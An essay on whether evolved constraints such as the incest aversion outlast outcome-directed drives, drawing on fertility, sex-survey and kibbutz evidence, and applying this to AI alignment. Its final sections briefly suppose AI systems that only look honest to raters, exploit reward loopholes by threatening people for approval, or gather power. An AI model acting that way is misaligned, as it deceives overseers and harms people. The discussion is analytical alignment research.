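Whatever its origin, the desire for a child aims at an outcome, by the test of substitutes. *Views of male childhood cancer survivors on fertility preservation and restoration* reports interviews with five men, four of whom wanted a biological child and were very willing to undergo examinations and treatment to have one. The sample is tiny, but many people at fertility clinics make the same choice and will take whatever route leads to a child.

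This makes the desire for a child a better candidate than the sex drive for a goal close to fitness. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* roughly agrees, arguing that wanting children keeps people fairly close to what evolution was "trying" to achieve. A commenter replied that wanting children is another motive that evolution cobbled together, like the desire for sex, and only a little less obviously off target. The commenter noted that people often devote themselves to one or two children, when having fifteen and losing seven would leave more descendants. Another reader doubted this, since in the past the eight survivors might have been half-starved and unable to find mates.

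The commenter's main point holds even if the arithmetic is wrong, because people's reasons for wanting children are not about fitness. *What do we need kids for?* lists motives from earlier studies, including status, fun, a sense of accomplishment, duty to society and economic usefulness. Women in *Perceptions and experiences of fertility preservation in female patients with cancer* gave reasons closer to fitness, speaking of a child as a continuation of themselves and wondering what it would look like. But wanting a child who resembles you is different from wanting to pass on genes, which you can't see. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks whether people who care about having children fundamentally care that those children have genomes, and suggests that the children might one day switch to silicon. A parent who would be happy with that, so long as the children were still themselves,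 does not want copies of genes.

The desire also responds to cues, as a proxy drive would. In Finnish surveys that Rotkirch describes, about one person in seven first felt baby fever when falling in love or in a steady relationship, and a similar share when a friend or relative had a child. Finnish records show that people who had lost a parent or sibling tended to have their first child earlier, while those who stood to lose more income by becoming parents tended to have it later. Such cues may once have indicated a good time to reproduce, but someone who wants a baby because a friend had one isn't estimating how many descendants they will have.

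A motive can therefore aim at an outcome without aiming at fitness, but the comparison between constraints and goals treats the two as the same. The desire to care for a child also aims at an outcome. It is usually a concern for one particular child, so news of another pregnancy won't console a parent whose son is seriously ill. A new child could make up for a lost one in terms of fitness, but hardly any parent sees it that way.

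### An appetite is not a constraint

The sex drive is an appetite that moves people to perform an act, and usually to repeat it, whereas the aversion to incest is a constraint that only stops them from performing one. This difference weakens the defender's reply that, because both are about acts, the survival of one is evidence that the other is durable.

The difference shows up when people plan. Suppose a man has sex 40 times a year. If he spent the next three years entirely on his career, he would have no sex during that time, but his money and standing would then raise the figure to 80 a year. Over ten years, he can expect to have sex 400 times if he carries on as he is, and 560 times (7 × 80) if he focuses on his career first. An appetite that takes the future into account favours the three years of work, whereas a constraint, such as a flat refusal to lie, doesn't allow this kind of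 trade between now and later.

An appetite for sex can therefore give people a reason to gather resources. *Neuroscience of human sexual attraction triggers* proposes that people, and women more than men on average, can become attracted to someone whose presence makes their heart race, and that rich, famous and powerful people have this effect because they could change one's life. This mechanism is speculative, but if status attracts partners for any reason, someone who wants sex has a reason to want status. Rotkirch reports the broader view from evolutionary demography that competition for status and resources is ultimately driven by competition for partners and the means to raise children. This is a claim about the evolutionary function of ambition, and plenty of ambitious people want status for its own sake without thinking about sex.

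Some people have clearly used power to get sex. A sultan with a large harem needed a palace, guards and taxes to pay for them. A person can comply with a constraint, such as avoiding incest, by doing nothing, even when poor, powerless or asleep. Satisfying an appetite requires doing something, and money and influence often help. Carlsmith traced the incentive to seek power to caring about consequences over a long enough time. Someone who plans years ahead for sex meets both conditions, even though they want an act rather than an outcome.

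The line between aiming at an act and aiming at an outcome is not perfectly sharp. People whose appetites are easily satisfied, such as a man content with sex once a week, have little reason to seek power. A constraint, such as refusing to commit incest, can also turn into an aim. Someone who wants nobody anywhere to commit incest has an outcome to pursue, and might campaign for new laws and more police to enforce them. People often express both attitudes in the same words.

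Showing that an appetite has lasted also takes different evidence from showing that a constraint has. For an appetite, it is enough to find that people still perform the act when they get the chance. Contraception removed one of the main reasons to abstain from sex, so the sex drive survived a change that made it easier to act on. A constraint has lasted only if people keep refusing the act when they would gain something from it. Often the gain is sex itself, and a monk finds his vow of celibacy hard to keep because the sex drive is so durable.

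## How evolved drives and aversions have fared in modern conditions

Adults in several rich countries now have much less sex than adults did in 1990. If that is because they want it less, the objector can no longer say that the sex drive has survived modern life. Even if they want it as much as ever, their desire may no longer have the effect that selection kept it for. The same two questions, whether a drive or aversion persists and whether it still serves its function, apply to the desire for children, the pursuit of status, the aversion to incest and the reluctance to hurt people.

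### Whether people want sex less

Britain's national survey of sexual behaviour, Natsal, has run about once a decade since 1990, with the fourth round running from September 2022 to January 2024. Comparisons over time cover only people aged 16 to 44, because all four rounds included those ages (Science Media Centre, *The sex lives of people in Britain*). *Major shifts in sex lives of people in Britain* (2026), from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which helps run the survey, reports that adults under 45 have sex twice a month on average, down from four times in 1990. Willmoth's *Scientists have been studying Britons’ sex lives for more than 30 years* (2026) gives the 2010 figure as three times a month. About one in three people aged 16 to 24 has never had sex, up from one in five between 1990 and 2010.

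Americans report a similar fall. In 1990, 55% of adults aged 18 to 64 had sex at least weekly, but by 2024 that share was 37%, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The Sex Recession*. The institute is a think tank that promotes marriage, but its figures come from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. About a thousand people answered this question in 2024, so that year's figure could be off by about three points, much less than the 18-point fall.

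The decline in sex seems to have gone furthest in Japan. BBC Science Focus' *Japanese people still aren't having sex. And nobody knows why* describes online surveys from the 2020s in which about half of adults aged 20 to 49 had not had sex in the past year. Online surveys can attract unusual people, and better samples show a slower change. *Trends in heterosexual inexperience among young adults in Japan* (Ghaznavi, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2019) used seven rounds of the country's National Fertility Survey. The South China Morning Post's *Why are Japanese losing interest in sex?* reports its finding that the share of men aged 18 to 39 who had never had sex with a woman rose from 20.0% in 1992 to 25.8% in 2015.

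One possible explanation is that fewer people have a partner. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who lived with a partner fell from 42% to 32%. In Japan, *The herbivore’s dilemma* found that the share of women aged 18 to 39 who were single rose from 27.4% to 40.7% between 1992 and 2015, and the share of men from 40.3% to 50.8%.

But the decline in marriage can't explain all of the decline in how often Americans have sex. The Institute for Family Studies finds that 46% of married adults have sex weekly, compared with about 34% of unmarried adults. At that gap, even if everyone went from married to unmarried, the overall figure would fall by only 12 points. This is a rough bound, since the gap may once have been wider. The share of married adults who have sex weekly also fell, from 59% between 1996 and 2008 to 49% between 2010 and 2024.

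British couples went through the same change earlier. *Changes in, and factors associated with, frequency of sex in Britain* (Wellings, Palmer and colleagues, 2019) compared the surveys that ended in 2001 and 2012. The share of single people who had gone without sex for a month stayed near 46% for women and 47% for men. Among women who were married or living with a partner, it rose from 9.2% to 15.1%. Among men in couples, the share who had sex ten or more times a month fell from 24.1% to 15.5%.

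The same surveys asked people who had had a partner in the past year whether they would prefer to have sex more often. The share who said yes rose from 39.1% to 50.6% among women and from 51.2% to 64.3% among men, and it rose most among couples. This increase is hard to explain if desire fell as much as frequency did, because people who had come to want less sex would have been content with less. It doesn't show that desire grew, since a man who still wants sex four times a month but now has it twice would also say he wants more.

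It's less clear what keeps people from having sex. Overwork may not be the reason, since Wellings and colleagues found that people with jobs had sex more often than people without them, and men who worked full-time hours had it more often than men who worked part-time. The Institute for Family Studies blames screens, partly because married people reported less sex when their spouse used a phone or computer during their time together. But unhappy couples may use their phones more, so the cause could run the other way.

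According to Willmoth, the British researchers think that the growing number of young people with no sexual experience could largely explain the long decline. But that number held steady before 2010, so it can't explain the decline in those years. The increase since then also seems too small to explain all of the later decline. The share of people aged 16 to 24 who have never had sex rose by 13 points, but they make up roughly a third of those under 45, so this raises the share for the whole group by only about 4 points.

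Many of these young people still have a sex drive. In the latest British survey, half of young women and almost nine in ten young men had watched pornography in the past year. The researchers caution that the survey doesn't show how such behaviours are connected, so pornography may or may not be replacing partners. But the sex drive of those who watch it may be responding to a cue even further from reproduction than sex with contraception, much as the taste for ripe fruit now draws people to ice cream.

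The best evidence that the sex drive has weakened comes from Japan. The Asia Business Daily's *64% of Japanese Couples Are 'Sexless'* describes a Japan Family Planning Association survey that found a significant drop in young men's desire for sex. *Three decades of change in frequency of sexual intercourse and sexual function* (Sato, Tsujimura and colleagues, 2026) compared Japanese men in 1991 and 2023. In every age group, more men in 2023 reported never having morning erections. Men have these erections whether or not they have a partner, so a shortage of partners can't easily explain the change, although poorer health might.

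In 2021, one in three unmarried Japanese people aged 18 to 34 did not want a romantic relationship, but some of them may have once wanted one and given up. BBC Science Focus notes that men who are unemployed, in temporary or part-time work, or poorly paid are far more likely than others never to have had sex. *Trends in Frequency of Sexual Activity and Number of Sexual Partners* reports a similar pattern among American men, with the growth in sexual inactivity between 2000 and 2018 occurring mainly among the unmarried. A loss of desire alone would not obviously explain why inactivity is concentrated among men with little money.

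The British and American evidence therefore suggests that people's opportunities for sex, or their willingness to act on them, have fallen more than their desire. In Japan, desire itself may also have declined somewhat. But most Japanese adults have had sex and many others want to, so the drive has at most weakened.

### Births and the number of children people want

Sex still accounts for nearly all births, even in countries where fertility treatment is common. In the United Kingdom, about one birth in thirty follows IVF. But sex produces far fewer children than it used to. The usual measure of this is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her fertile years at a given year's birth rates.

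| Place | Total fertility rate, 2024 |
|---|---|
| World | about 2.25 |
| United States | just under 1.6 |
| England and Wales | 1.41 |
| Japan | 1.15 |
| South Korea | 0.75 |

The world figure comes from the United Nations and the others from national statistical agencies. In 1990 the world rate was about 3.3 births per woman. These rates can exaggerate a decline when women are postponing births, because children aren't counted until they are born. South Korea's rate has been so low for so long that postponement can't be the main reason.

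To judge how badly sex now serves its reproductive function, we need to compare how many surviving children women have today with how many they had as foragers. The !Kung women whom Nancy Howell studied had 4.7 births on average. Roughly half of all children in forager societies died before adulthood, so a woman with 4.7 births could expect two to two and a half of her children to survive. The average over most of prehistory must have been close to two, because the human population hardly grew. Even though almost every child in a rich country now survives, women in England and Wales are on course for about 40% fewer surviving children than the !Kung had, and women in South Korea for about 70% fewer. Worldwide, the number of surviving children per woman is still about the same as it was for foragers.

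The desire for children is far from disappearing. A United Nations Population Fund survey of more than 14,000 people in 14 countries, published in 2025, found that two children was the most common ideal. Among respondents over 50, 31% had had fewer children than they wanted and 12% had had more. When asked what had limited or would limit the size of their families, 39% of respondents mentioned money, and only about 12% mentioned infertility or difficulty conceiving.

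In Japan's 2021 National Fertility Survey, married couples gave 2.25 children as their ideal on average, and unmarried people who intended to marry wanted about 1.8. The fertility rate that year was 1.30. So a large part of Japan's low birth rate comes from people who want children but don't have them, often because they have not found someone to marry.

There is also some evidence that the desire for children is weakening. Willmoth reports that the share of British women who did not want children roughly doubled in a decade, from 8% to 17%. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found that the share of childless adults under 50 who thought they were unlikely to have children rose from 37% in 2018 to 47% in 2023. People who want children also want fewer. Between 1936 and 1967, more than 60% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that the ideal family had at least three children,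 compared with 45% in 2023.

Among the motives considered here, this is the best evidence that an outcome-directed drive has started to fail, since it concerns what people want and not just what happens to them. It isn't proof, because nobody surveyed women in ancestral conditions, when unreliable contraception meant that sex led to children whether or not people wanted them. Perhaps one woman in six would always have preferred to have none. Selection for a strong desire for children would have been weaker as long as the desire for sex led people to have them anyway and the desire to protect them took over once they were born.

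The family size people call ideal also reflects both what they want and what they expect to be possible. A couple who say two may want three but know that nurseries are expensive. Most people still want at least one child and make large sacrifices for the children they have, so the desire for children mostly persists, though people want fewer and a growing minority want none.

### Men's status in Quebec

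People still want status. In 1998 the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the first option, which would leave them poorer but ahead of everyone else. The choice was hypothetical, but plenty of people make similar choices with real money when they buy expensive watches.

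In many traditional societies, high-ranking men had more children, but the pursuit of status may no longer have that effect. In *Cultural and Reproductive Success in Industrial Societies* (1993), the anthropologist Daniel Pérusse asked several hundred men in Quebec about their income, education, occupation, children, and sexual partners over the past year. He found that men with higher status did not have more children.

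Pérusse then estimated how many pregnancies the men would have caused without contraception. The estimate gives extra weight to new partners, because a woman who is already pregnant can't conceive. Suppose each act has a 3% chance of causing a pregnancy. A man who has sex 100 times in a year with one woman can expect 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.95 pregnancies. If he has sex ten times with each of ten women, he can expect 10 × (1 − 0.97¹⁰), or about 2.6.

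Status mattered a great deal on this measure, accounting for as much as 62% of the variation in some groups of men. Pérusse concluded that without contraception and monogamy, high-status men would still have more children. The estimate relies on what men told an interviewer about their sexual partners, and high-status men might exaggerate more than others. Even so, the pattern fits a drive that still leads to sex but no longer to children.

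In 2008 Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet studied British men born in a single week of 1958 and found that those with higher incomes had more children, mainly because fewer of them remained childless. Records of Swedish men show a similar link. If women prefer to have children with men who earn well, status could still help men reproduce even when everyone uses contraception, though apparently less than it helped a sultan. Among women, high earnings have often gone with fewer children. The motive to seek status looks as strong as ever, but its effect on reproduction has weakened, and more so for some people than for others.

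### The aversion to incest and its cue

In 1891 the Finnish sociologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together in early childhood feel little sexual interest in each other as adults. Tooby and Cosmides used the same idea to explain why children raised together on a kibbutz rarely married each other, arguing that the mind treats a shared childhood as a sign of kinship.

The best-known figures come from the anthropologist Joseph Shepher, who examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up on kibbutzim. Only 14 were between members of the same childhood group, and none of those 14 couples had been together throughout their first six years. Nobody had forbidden such marriages. The numbers overstate the effect, though. Marriages within a group would have been uncommon even without any aversion, because the groups were small and the children in each were about the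 same age, while women tend to marry men a little older than themselves.

Arthur Wolf found a stronger test in Taiwan. Some families there adopted a baby girl and raised her with their son, intending the two to marry. Other couples first met as adults, often on their wedding day. Wolf compared the two kinds of marriage using household records of more than 14,000 women. Couples who had grown up together had roughly a quarter to a third fewer children and divorced about three times as often. The effect was strongest when the girl was adopted before age three. Some people told Wolf that a father had stood outside the bedroom with a stick to keep a reluctant couple inside.

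Poor treatment doesn't seem to explain the difference in fertility, though adopted girls may have had worse food and care. Wolf found that adopted girls who married someone from another household had about as many children as other women.

The Taiwanese marriages show how the aversion holds up when people have reasons to overcome it. Most people are never tempted to sleep with a sibling, so their aversion goes untested. These couples had a duty to their parents, a need for sons and no law against sex with each other, and many still avoided it. But most of them eventually had children, so the aversion worked as a strong deterrent that other reasons could outweigh, rather than an absolute rule.

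Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2007), in *The Architecture of Human Kin Detection*, looked for the cues that the mind uses to recognise siblings. They surveyed about 600 people on how disgusting they would find sex with a particular sibling, how many favours they had recently done that sibling, and whether they would donate a kidney to them. An older child can usually see its mother caring for a newborn, which is a very reliable sign that the baby is a sibling. People who had seen this reported strong disgust and generosity however long they had lived with the sibling. Younger siblings can't have seen an older one as a newborn, and their answers varied with how many years they had shared a home.

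The same two cues predicted both disgust and generosity, which suggests that the mind uses a single estimate of kinship for both. The evidence comes from what people say about imagined sex with a sibling and hypothetical kidney donations. Still, a general taboo against incest would not easily produce this pattern, because every participant had learned the same taboo, yet the importance of years of living together depended on whether someone was the older or the younger sibling.

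Some researchers dispute the kibbutz evidence. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, interviewed 60 people who had grown up in the communal system. Few described any disgust towards members of their group, and many remembered being attracted to some of them. Shor and Simchai argue that tightly knit groups discouraged romance because it would have disrupted them. But in a later study, Lieberman and Thalma Lobel found that kibbutz members who had lived together longer reported more aversion to sex with each other, as Westermarck's account predicts.

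Both findings could be right. Living together might reduce attraction without eliminating it, and teenagers can be attracted to someone they would never approach. Shor and Simchai's interviews count against the idea that a shared childhood eliminates desire, but they don't explain why Taiwanese couples who had met earlier had fewer children.

The aversion also misfires. When unrelated children grow up together, it keeps apart couples who could have had healthy children. In Taiwan, it reduced the fitness of the people who had it, even though selection had favoured it for increasing fitness. When siblings grow up apart, it may not develop. Patrick Stübing grew up in an adoptive family in Germany, met his biological sister as an adult and had four children with her. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights upheld his conviction for incest. This is only one case, but Irene Bevc and Irwin Silverman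 also found that siblings who had spent a long time apart in early childhood were more likely than others to have had intercourse.

Modern medicine can create more cases of siblings who grow up apart and so don't develop the usual aversion to each other as partners. The sperm donor Jonathan Meijer's children mostly grew up in different households, and the Dutch court that stopped him from donating was worried that they could unknowingly form relationships with each other.

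Close inbreeding remains rare. In 2019 Loic Yengo, Naomi Wray and Peter Visscher searched the DNA of about 450,000 people of European ancestry in Britain for signs that their parents were at least as closely related as half-siblings. They found 125, or about one in 3,600. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because volunteers for such studies tend to be healthier than average. Law and custom also help keep the rate low, as do small families, since an only child has no sibling to avoid.

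Close inbreeding also seems to have been uncommon in the past. Harald Ringbauer and colleagues examined DNA from 1,785 people who lived during the last 45,000 years, and only 54 (3%) appeared to have parents as closely related as first cousins. So the aversion probably still works about as well as it ever did. That may be less because constraints are strong than because most siblings still grow up together.

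The aversion to incest persists even when its function is not at stake. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt described a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and enjoy it. Most people who heard the story said it was wrong, even after they ran out of reasons. Sexual desire and disgust at incest both persist despite contraception because they respond to their old cues, regardless of whether anyone can get pregnant.

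### The reluctance to harm with one's own hands

In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Fiery Cushman and colleagues asked 108 people either to perform pretend acts of violence, to watch someone else perform them, or to make similar movements without a pretend victim. The violent acts included hitting an experimenter's false leg with a hammer, firing a disabled gun at his face and smashing a lifelike baby doll against a table. Everyone knew that no one could get hurt, but those who performed the acts still had the strongest physical stress response, measured by the narrowing of their blood vessels.

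Concern for a victim can't fully explain this, because there was no victim, and people who only watched saw the same hammer hit the same leg. People seem to dislike the act itself, as the householder who fears beetles dislikes picking up the beetle. But a stress response doesn't show that someone would refuse to act. The participants went through with the acts, and soldiers and surgeons can learn to do much worse things.

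Stanley Milgram's experiments from the 1960s showed that this reluctance was stronger when people had to use their own hands, but that a man in authority could often overcome it. An experimenter told volunteers to give what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks to another man. When the man was in the next room, about 65% of the volunteers continued to the highest level. When they had to force his hand onto a metal plate to deliver the shock, 30% did. In another version, someone else pressed the switch while the volunteer did a less direct task, and more than 90% went along with it.

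Law and upbringing may account for much of this reluctance to use violence. Cushman has suggested that it is partly learned, like a habit. Children who hit others get into trouble, and eventually hitting feels bad even when nobody will punish them. If so, the reluctance resembles the lever-pressing of overtrained rats, with punishment in place of food. It would still constrain behavior, but it would be better evidence about how childhood training lasts than about how evolved motives do.

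Historical homicide rates also suggest that institutions play a large role. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that England had more than 20 homicides a year for every 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages, compared with about one now. Human genes have hardly changed in that time. Part of the drop comes from better medicine, which saves many people who would once have died of stab wounds, but courts, police and different ways of raising boys probably explain much more.

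People's aversion to killing can fail on a large scale when authorities encourage it. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, or roughly one in six or seven adult Hutu men. Many of them used machetes and clubs. Most men did not take part, despite considerable pressure and danger. Aversion to killing may have held many of them back, but others may have stayed away out of fear or for lack of opportunity.

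It's hard to say whether the aversion to hurting people still serves its function, because researchers disagree about what that function is. It may have protected people from revenge, or kept them from injuring relatives and allies they depended on. Whatever its function, the cue is the sight and feel of hurting someone close by, and modern weapons remove it. A bomber crew can kill thousands of people without the sensations that upset Cushman's volunteers when they hit a plastic leg. Like the aversion to incest, the aversion to hurting people isn't triggered when the usual cues are missing.

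### Cannell's population count

The claim that evolved drives misfire in modern conditions may seem at odds with a human population of more than eight billion. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are one of evolution's greatest successes. Cannell measures success by how many copies of a species' genes exist, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. On this view, the species is a success even though people use condoms and many have no children. If intelligence had turned humans away from reproduction, they would have died out, and we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that died out this way.

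Critics replied that fitness is relative, so selection doesn't favour large populations as such. The commenter TekhneMakre gave the example of a gene that helps its carriers slightly while making everyone in the species reproduce less.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that carriers always have 5% more offspring than non-carriers, and that for every 10% of the population that carries the gene, everyone has 2% fewer offspring than they otherwise would. The gene will keep spreading because carriers always have more offspring than non-carriers. Once everyone carries it, the reduction reaches 20%, so each individual leaves 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times as many offspring as before. A population that was stable at first now shrinks by 16% each generation.

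Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and whole species, so a gene this harmful might eventually disappear along with its carriers. That can happen, but groups die out much more slowly than individuals, and TekhneMakre argues that nearly all of selection's power comes from competition within a population. Cannell also insisted that humans count as a success on any reasonable measure. This is true if the only alternative is extinction, but the dispute about human goals is over whether people do what would make their own genes more common, which is a much higher standard. A couple who could support five children and choose to have one fall well short of it, however large the human population is.

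Population size is even weaker evidence of what anyone wants. One commenter proposed measuring success by total body mass and noted that cattle would then rank above humans. Cattle are so numerous because people like beef and milk, which doesn't show that cows have kept fitness as a goal. Wheat, which has no goals, would also rank as very successful by this measure.

Another participant in the discussion makes a better argument for Cannell's side. Groups with few children will shrink, and people who love having children will leave more descendants, so selection should eventually correct the low birth rates. This could well happen if modern conditions last for many generations and the relevant differences are heritable. But a stronger desire for children in later generations would not show that people today have kept such a desire. One respondent doubts that selection can keep up, because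 culture and technology now change much faster than genes.

By Cannell's count, human drives worldwide still produce about as many surviving children per woman as they did for foragers, so it is an exaggeration to say they have stopped serving reproduction altogether. This affects the second column of scores below but not the first. The scores are rough judgements, since nobody has measured these five dispositions on a common scale.

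| Disposition | Kind | Persistence | Service of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire for sex | Appetite for an act, usually with a particular partner | High in Britain and the US; possibly weaker in Japan | Reduced: sex still produces nearly all children, but far fewer in rich countries |
| Desire for children | Outcome-directed drive | Fairly high, but for smaller families and absent in a growing minority | Partial: many people have fewer children than they want |
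| Men's pursuit of status | Outcome-directed drive | High | Mixed: more sexual partners but no more children in Quebec; more children in Britain |
| Aversion to incest | Constraint | High where children grew up together; often missing where siblings grew up apart | High overall, though it also blocks unrelated couples |
| Reluctance to harm with one's own hands | Constraint, probably learned in part | Moderate: it varies with law and upbringing and can give way to authority | Uncertain: its function is disputed, and distant weapons bypass it |

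## What is left of the contrast for AI training

The comparison between constraints and goals measures the aversion to incest by whether it persists, but the pursuit of fitness by whether it serves its function. Because these measures differ, the comparison can't show which kind of motive lasts better.

### Comparing like with like

A fair version would set evolved constraints beside evolved drives for outcomes and measure both in the same way. It would go like this:

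1. Selection gave people both constraints and outcome-directed drives.
2. Modern conditions have put both under strain.
3. The constraints have come through better.
4. They have done so because they are constraints.
5. AI training is enough like selection for the same thing to happen there.

Premise 1 is true, though upbringing seems to supply part of the reluctance to hurt people. Premise 3 fails if the measure is persistence. People still want status and, for the most part, children about as reliably as they avoid sex with the siblings they grew up with. They want both more reliably than they refuse to kill when an authority tells them to. If the measure is how well each trait still serves its function, the aversion to incest does better, because close inbreeding is rare while many people have fewer children than they want. The reluctance to hurt people can't count as further support, because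 researchers disagree about its function. Premise 3 therefore holds only for one constraint compared with a couple of drives, on one of two measures.

Much of that lead may come from a failure of premise 2. A motive serves its function only if it still operates and if its cue, or the thing it aims at, still goes with what it went with in ancestral conditions. As a rough approximation:

service of function = persistence × reliability of the link

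Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aversion to incest and men's desire for status both operate at 95% of their old strength. If 98% of siblings still grow up together, the aversion contributes about 93% as much to fitness as it once did. If status brings men only a third of the extra children it once did, the desire for status contributes about 32% as much. Because both motives kept the same share of their strength, the whole gap comes from changes in their environment. If two thirds of siblings grew up apart, the aversion's figure would also be 32%. Where unrelated children have grown up together, as on the kibbutz, the aversion has misfired much as the drives have.

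Premise 4 faces several rival explanations. There are very few cases, and people cite incest partly because that aversion lasted. Someone who started from the reluctance to kill might have concluded that constraints are fragile. Law, religion and gossip also reinforce the aversion to incest, whereas governments have sometimes discouraged having children, as China did when it fined many couples for having a second child.

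Keeping the aversion also takes little sacrifice. Avoiding a brother or sister rules out a handful of people among thousands of possible partners, while raising a child takes money and work for about two decades. When keeping the aversion required more sacrifice, as in the Taiwanese marriages between people raised together, most couples eventually had children. A fair test would compare a constraint and a drive that require equal sacrifice.

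Finally, the line between acts and outcomes depends partly on how a motive is described. Aversion to incest can be described as wanting a life that contains no sex with a sibling, which is an outcome, and parental love as wanting to feed, carry and teach a child, which are acts. Choices across time could distinguish a strict constraint from a preference about outcomes, since a strict constraint forbids one violation now even if it would prevent five later. Hardly anyone has faced that choice about incest, so the human evidence doesn't show that the aversion is the strict kind of constraint that interests AI researchers.

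### What selection failed to install

People draw two lessons about AI from low birth rates, often without separating them. The first is that humans had fitness as a goal and lost it when conditions changed. The second is that selection has favoured reproductive success for as long as there has been life, but never made it anyone's goal. If humans never pursued fitness, the first lesson is false and the second is stronger, because there was no earlier period in which selection had made fitness a goal.

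Yudkowsky and Soares's warning depends on training failing to give an AI system the intended goal in the first place. Even if a system reliably produces the outcome developers reward, they don't know that it is aiming at that outcome. Yudkowsky's wording sometimes suggests instead that a goal was lost, as when he writes that humans did not "break alignment" with reproductive fitness immediately after they took up farming. But the alignment that later broke was only a match between people's behaviour and what fitness required, just as a hatchling turtle's path matches the direction of the sea.

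Soares also argues that a partial match should not reassure us. Most parents would still love a child who had no genome, so technology that made such children possible would take parents further from fitness without changing what they love. Soares expects something similar from an AI system whose aims only overlap with human welfare. The mismatch might be invisible in training and become enormous once the system could pursue its aims to extremes. This argument also assumes that the system will pursue them that far, which the human case can't support.

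Sotala draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. People were selected to care about their children, among many other things, and they still do. On this reading, training an AI system to care about human values is more like selecting people to care about children than like selecting them for fitness, so the human record is weak evidence that trained motives will last. Trained motives might even last better in an AI system than evolved ones do in people, because people choose childlessness to satisfy other evolved desires, and a system trained to care about one thing would have fewer competing desires.

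In a later exchange with leogao, Sotala separated two claims that the warning can contain. Sotala accepts that once conditions change, nothing keeps a motive serving the purpose for which a process built it. But Sotala rejects the claim that we should expect the resulting behaviour to depart so far from the original goal that it is almost unrecognizable.

This dispute is mainly about what a developer's target corresponds to, and less about human history. A developer who wants an honest system may reward the answers that human raters judge to be honest. Sotala's comparison with parents is apt if training then produces a system that cares about honesty, while Soares's comparison with fitness is closer if the system cares about looking honest to raters. Both systems might give the same answers throughout training, and we can't infer from birth rates which one to expect.

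Neither reading favours constraints. Selection gave humans neither an aversion to inbreeding as such nor a desire for fitness. Similarly, a developer who penalizes lying could end up with a system that avoids only the kinds of lie that testers catch. The desire to look after children, Sotala's best example of a motive that lasted, is a desire for an outcome.

### Whether evolution is a good model of AI training

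Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy altogether. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly outpace the methods that had kept it safe. Pope argues that evolution works on two levels and AI training does not. Genes build a brain, the brain learns for a lifetime and dies, and selection then makes one small change to the mix of genes. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. AI developers, by contrast, directly adjust the network that does the thinking.

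On Pope's account, ancestral and modern people are therefore different "training runs". Nobody alive today learned what to want on the ancestral savanna. Modern people have the same kind of brain, but it learned from different experiences and came to want somewhat different things. AI developers worry about a different case, in which a single system learns in one setting and then behaves differently in another.

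This distinction also weakens the case for constraints. Each child acquires the aversion to incest anew, usually by growing up with siblings, as children always have. The aversion's apparent persistence over thousands of years, which made it seem impressive, therefore shows mainly that similar upbringings produce similar aversions.

Pope's argument doesn't rule out all the human evidence, because some people live through a change in their setting. Women who were already adults when the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960 had formed their desires without it, and many soon began taking it. They had learned in one setting and were acting in another, and their desires stayed much the same while the effects of acting on them changed. This is evidence that drives persist, but it includes no constraint to compare them with.

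Pope also thinks the mismatch between human values and fitness was easy to predict, because the brain's reward signals did not include fitness. That is a fair reason to expect less mismatch when a developer writes the signal. But the developer's signal can still leave out something the developer wants, such as truth when a rater can't tell a true answer from a plausible one. Pope expects that training a model to do something in one circumstance makes it more likely to do similar things in similar circumstances. This applies to both refusing and pursuing, and it leaves open how similar the circumstances have to be.

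Developers have further advantages over selection. They can reward a refusal for its own sake, even when refusing means failing at the task, whereas selection could keep a constraint only if, on balance, it helped its bearers leave descendants. They can also train on rules stated in words. A rule against sex with siblings covers siblings who grew up apart, as long as they know they are siblings, but the evolved aversion may never form in them. And developers start with models already trained on a great deal of text about honesty, fraud and consent, while selection acted on creatures that had no concept of inclusive fitness.

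These advantages help with outcomes as much as with constraints, because a model that has the concept of falsifying a patient's record also has the concept of the patient recovering. The better argument for constraints is that violations are often easier to check than outcomes. A grader can see from a log that an agent altered a record, but might have to wait years to learn whether a drug programme saved lives. This argument does not depend on evolution, and it applies only to violations the grader can recognize.

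Even a well-chosen signal can do harm if training goes on too long. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers a future AI system that keeps learning from reward until its desires closely match the reward, including its loopholes. If human approval is part of the reward, the system may learn that threatening people is a good way to get it. Human compassion doesn't seem to decay like this. The essay imagines an offer to destroy a planet of happy aliens, whom nobody will ever meet, in exchange for a small bubble tea for one's spouse. It suggests that a decent person refuses because the brain updates its sense of compassion only when other people are present, so it doesn't gradually learn that cruelty to distant strangers brings no penalty.

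The aversion to incest may be protected in a similar way, since contact in the first few years seems to matter most. If so, some motives last because they can change only at certain times, and a developer could protect a goal this way as easily as a constraint. But a motive that has stopped changing also keeps its mistakes, and may extend badly to situations nobody foresaw.

### Virtues and the pressure to seek power

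Carlsmith wanted constraints because they don't reward an AI system for gathering power. Matt MacDermott asked on LessWrong whether the same is true of agents moved by virtues. MacDermott's agent tries to embody a trait, such as being a loyal friend, and plans ahead only when the trait calls for it. Being a good friend might require it to organize a birthday party, and it would then work out how to get the guests there. MacDermott wondered whether the loyal friend, or an agent with an arbitrary trait that nobody would call a virtue, would have any reason to take over the world.

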